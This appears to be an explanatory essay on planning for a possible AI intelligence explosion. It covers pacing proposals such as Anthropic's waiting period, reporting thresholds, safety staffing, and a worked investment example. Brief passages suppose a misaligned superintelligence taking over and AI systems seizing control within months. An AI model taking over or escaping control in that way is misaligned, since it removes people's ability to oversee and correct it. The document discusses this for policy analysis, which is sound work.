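Planning is still useful even if nobody can foresee anything after the singularity. If a planner knows nothing about what happens after some date, a plan's effects after that date are no reason to choose or reject it. The planner should choose by the effects before that date, which still differ from plan to plan. The singularity may also come late or never. If it has a 30 percent chance of happening, someone who stops saving for retirement because of it has a 70 percent chance of needing the money.

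The conclusion also depends on the strong event horizon claim, which Vinge's argument does not support. If people can influence the goals of the first superhuman minds, what they do beforehand may matter more than usual.

Vinge held a view like this. He thought nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible, because competition between countries would defeat any ban. He also doubted that built-in rules would help, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would then favour the dangerous machines. Yet he wrote that "we are the initiators", and that people are free to set the initial conditions. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which something small can set off, and admitted that the right nudge may be hard to identify.

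Vernor Vinge suggested putting more effort into computers that make people more capable, such as software that helps teams think together. He had hoped this would be clearly safer than building separate machine minds. But in another version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he concluded only that it might give people more options, and worried that it could create "a rather sinister elite".

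In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the idea that the future of AI is inevitable, arguing that regulations change what companies find profitable, and so which uses of a technology succeed. Vinge's argument is strong against a ban in one country, but weaker against an agreement among everyone able to build the leading systems. That group is smaller than Vinge could have known in 1993, because those systems now need huge numbers of advanced chips.

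### Which problems can wait for better AI

There is a stronger argument for doing little now. If the first superintelligence has goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and no other plan will matter. If it has the right goals, it can solve the remaining problems itself. Either way, people should work on giving it the right goals and leave everything else for later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this argument for some problems and reject it for others.

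| Problem | Can it wait? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | AI may soon do far more than people can do now |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, when AI can help |
| People using AI to seize power | No | They could do it with weaker AI, and would then control the stronger AI |
| AI that damages public debate | No | It may arrive before AI that can help to govern it |
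| Rules for space and autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting them now, and they may last for decades |
| Agreements between rivals to share power | No | The winner will have no reason to sign |

Some solutions also take time that AI may not be able to save. Countries need years to negotiate a treaty, and politicians hold office for years. Officials who will have to make quick decisions need to learn the background first. Work done now can let governments use AI's help sooner. In 2025, a British or American civil servant working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to change the rules that restrict this use and train staff early.

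Their case for early agreements is that a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources is better than a 20 percent chance of having them all, because each additional unit of wealth matters less than the one before. For example, if the value of resources grows with their square root, a 20 percent chance of everything is worth only as much as a guaranteed 4 percent. Two rivals who do not know which of them will win can therefore both gain by promising to share.

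Such a deal works only if the rivals' estimates of their own chances are compatible. If each believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least a 64 percent share under the same square-root rule, and no deal can give both that much. Each would also have to trust the other to keep the promise after winning, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard to arrange.

A further objection they consider is that early rules may be bad. They note that the last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged, which shows that early decisions can last, but mistakes would last just as long. They accept that decision-makers in 1925 could not have foreseen the problems of the next hundred years, so they favour measures that improve decisions in general. They also suggest rules that are temporary or that take effect only on a condition, such as the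 space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of the Earth's.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparing for an intelligence explosion to buying home insurance, which has to be done before a fire starts. They argue that much of this preparation would have few downsides if no explosion happens. That is true of training officials, but not of slowing AI down, which could delay new medicines.

One of their suggestions is to speed up software progress now, so that less room for improvement remains when AI systems take over the research. This is riskier than it looks, because it would make the later explosion shorter and gentler only if the limit to improvement is fairly near. If the limit is far away, it would mainly make the explosion happen sooner.

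### Plans tied to speed instead of dates

A regulator that reviews AI models once a year assumes a steady pace of progress. If models improve about twice as fast as before, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, each annual review covers two years of progress at the old rate. At ten times the old speed, it would cover a decade. The regulator could instead hold a review whenever capability rises by a set amount on some index, so reviews become more frequent as progress speeds up.

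MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, because a long series of modest advances might otherwise never produce a consensus that something serious is happening. Their example is the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Whether a company had reached this point in 2026 depends on how "work" is defined. Anthropic had passed it by May if work is measured in code, and OpenAI's agents overtook its research staff around the middle of the year if it is measured in hours. Neither company had reached it if work means directing the research, because people still did most of that.

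A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. With Chan and colleagues' values for a software intelligence explosion, the time left is always about 4.2 times the length of the next doubling. A government that needs a year to pass and enforce a law must therefore start while doublings still take at least 2.8 months, which is about seven months into the 19-month process. In the version that Li and colleagues simulated with twofold steps, an observer could not be confident that progress was accelerating until month 17, on average. The government would therefore have to act on weak evidence and accept some false alarms. It could start with less burdensome measures, such as more frequent reporting, and save more burdensome ones for stronger evidence.

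### Reporting and thresholds

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Growth can be singular only if these times shrink towards zero, so a regulator could watch whether they keep falling or have reached a minimum. Ord does not assume that anyone could confirm an explosion this way, since no one can tell from measurements over a limited period how growth will end. The reports would also be easy to misread, because a company has many feedback loops running at once, and shorter pre-training runs might mean only that it had bought more chips.

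Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if the company observes the acceleration or expects it. The company relied on expectation when it declared the threshold met in November 2026. This approach lets it act before detecting an explosion, but makes the result depend on the company's own judgment, which outsiders cannot fully check.

Others want companies to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. A September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to agree immediately on a way to pace their work that third parties could verify. The letter presents such an agreement as an addition to legislation, because AI is likely to advance faster than lawmakers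 can act. Both approaches would let people prepare before they know how fast progress will be, but a shared pace would need a measure that rival companies accept.

### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September for slowing improvements in AI so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation:

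- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would also have to submit to testing and audits.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Governments and companies would pace the development of the most advanced AI.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks people can build it safely.

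The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a new model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days but Anthropic adopted only 14. The company may lengthen the wait.

Such a wait applies to every model that advances the state of the art, so nobody has to detect acceleration first. It has little effect while each round takes months, but matters more as rounds get shorter. The table shows the fastest growth possible if each round doubles capability and takes no time apart from the wait.

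| Waiting period | Most rounds in a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |

For comparison, software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months improves about sixfold in a year. Even the 90-day wait would allow faster growth than that, and the 14-day wait would rule out little except growth that reaches infinity. Experiments and training would slow each round further. But the rule as Anthropic worded it covers newly trained models, so an existing model could apparently keep rewriting its own scaffolding without waiting.

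Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait for each generation of models. If an intelligence explosion took six more generations, these waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, enough time to pass a law.

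According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano also wants AI development to pause until security and methods for controlling AI are much better, and he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf had objected to the September essay by asking why anyone should trust the AI industry to police itself when Amodei's company was winning the race.

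Other critics doubt that there is an emergency. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who does not see "the cause for concern" and expects AI simply to keep progressing. Narayanan also thinks an intelligence explosion is not close, but he thinks it would be better to regulate closed loops, in which AI systems build their successors without people, than to limit computing power or superintelligence. He values the steps that still require people because they keep people in control. A company that automated those steps would remove the delay that planners rely on when they treat AI as a normal technology.

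### Moving researchers to safety work

A company could also slow an explosion by assigning some of its AI researchers to safety work. If AI systems did all the research and half of them worked on safety, capability research would be only 38 percent as fast under Chan and colleagues' parameter values, and the 19-month explosion would take about 50 months. Progress would still accelerate, because the half working on capabilities would keep growing.

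Li and colleagues examined whether oversight could keep up with capability when a company gives oversight a fixed share of the effort. In their model, the long-run result depends on how strongly each kind of research benefits from better AI, and the size of the share affects it only in a borderline case. A company that promises a fixed percentage for safety would therefore also need to find out whether safety research speeds up as much as capability research.

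The company could stop the acceleration by moving a growing share of its researchers away from capability work. With the same values, progress would slow down if the number still doing that work grew only in proportion to software quality raised to the power 0.7. But by the time the software was a thousand times as efficient, only about 13 percent of the researchers could still be working on capability. A company with close rivals would find that very hard to accept.

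### Where the advice conflicts and where it agrees

Planners who expect an intelligence explosion want binding rules early, while those who want to keep options open should avoid rules that are hard to undo. Temporary rules can satisfy both groups. For example, countries could agree not to send probes beyond the solar system until some future date or until most countries approve.

The conflict over slowing AI is harder to resolve. A slower pace is valuable if mistakes during an intelligence explosion would be permanent. If AI is a normal technology, delaying it means more deaths and less wealth, for little gain. Amodei knows this harm personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The choice depends on how likely an explosion is and how much safer a delay would make it.

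Better measurement is useful under every reading. It gives data to people who extrapolate trends, warning to those who fear an intelligence explosion, and a clearer picture of the changes to those who want to adapt. Secure computer systems are also useful whether AI improves slowly or quickly. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and moved staff to security and monitoring. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

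The same list should include independent evaluators, officials who know how to use AI, and emergency plans that governments can carry out quickly. These measures are fairly cheap, and none requires a correct forecast, but they are probably not enough if Häggström or Christiano is right.

### What interest rates and share prices can tell a planner

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that financial markets provide a test of whether people expect a transformation soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In either case, borrowers would have to offer lenders more. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

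real interest rate = impatience + growth in consumption + yearly risk of death for everyone

If impatience adds 1 percentage point, people expect growth of 2 percent, and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If people expected growth of 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent. If they expected a 10 percent chance of extinction every year, with growth still at 2 percent, it would be 13 percent. Long-term rates are far below these levels, which suggests that most investors do not expect an explosion soon.

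But investors can be wrong, as professional forecasters of AI progress have been. The formula also treats everyone as one average person. If most workers expected AI to take their jobs while a few owners became rich, the workers might save more, which would push interest rates down. Low rates are therefore better evidence against widely shared abundance than against an intelligence explosion.

In *Hedging the AI Singularity*, the economist Andrew Chen argues that AI shares may be expensive partly because they insure their owners against a singularity that would be bad for most people. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will eliminate their job, and puts $10,000 into shares that would be worth $40,000 if it does and $2,500 if it doesn't. On average the worker gains nothing, but they would have the $40,000 when they had lost their wages.

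Shares in AI companies are incomplete insurance. The profits might go to companies that ordinary people cannot invest in, although Anthropic has traded on the stock market since November 2026. Governments might tax the profits heavily, and shares would be worthless after human extinction. A person with modest savings also cannot afford to put most of them into one industry. Ordinary saving is useful whether AI stays a normal technology or takes people's jobs. It is wasted only if everyone becomes rich or dies, so a small chance of a singularity is a poor reason to stop saving.

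### One investment under two probabilities

A town needs a power station and has two options. One costs $100 million and lasts twenty years. The other costs $60 million, lasts ten years and could be replaced at the same price. Each earns $8 million a year. An intelligence explosion could make other sources of electricity so cheap that the station earns nothing after ten years.

To estimate the chance of this, the town could start with a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median researcher gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. If the town thinks there is a 50 percent chance that machines will reach that level within eight years, the chance of both is 10 percent. A town that finds the case for an explosion more convincing might use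 50 percent instead of 20.

| Option | Profit with no break | Profit if the station earns nothing after ten years | Average profit at 10 percent | Average profit at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One twenty-year station | $60 million | –$20 million | $52 million | $20 million |
| Ten-year station, replaced if still useful | $40 million | $20 million | $38 million | $30 million |

At 10 percent the town should build the long-lived station, and at 50 percent the short-lived one. The two are equally good at 33 percent, so the town only needs to know whether the forecast is above or below that.

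If the town discounts future money by 3 percent a year, the boundary falls sharply, to about 10 percent, because the short-lived station lets the town postpone part of the cost. The two options are then almost equal at a probability of 10 percent, which clearly favoured the long-lived station without discounting.

The town also has to decide what it expects a break to do. Faster AI progress could increase the demand for electricity instead of making the station obsolete. If the station's income doubled after ten years, the long-lived station would earn a profit of $140 million and the two short-lived ones $120 million. This $20 million advantage is the same as with no break, so even a high probability of that kind of break would be no reason to choose the short-lived station. The town therefore can't use a probability of "the singularity" without also knowing what is expected to happen to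 electricity.
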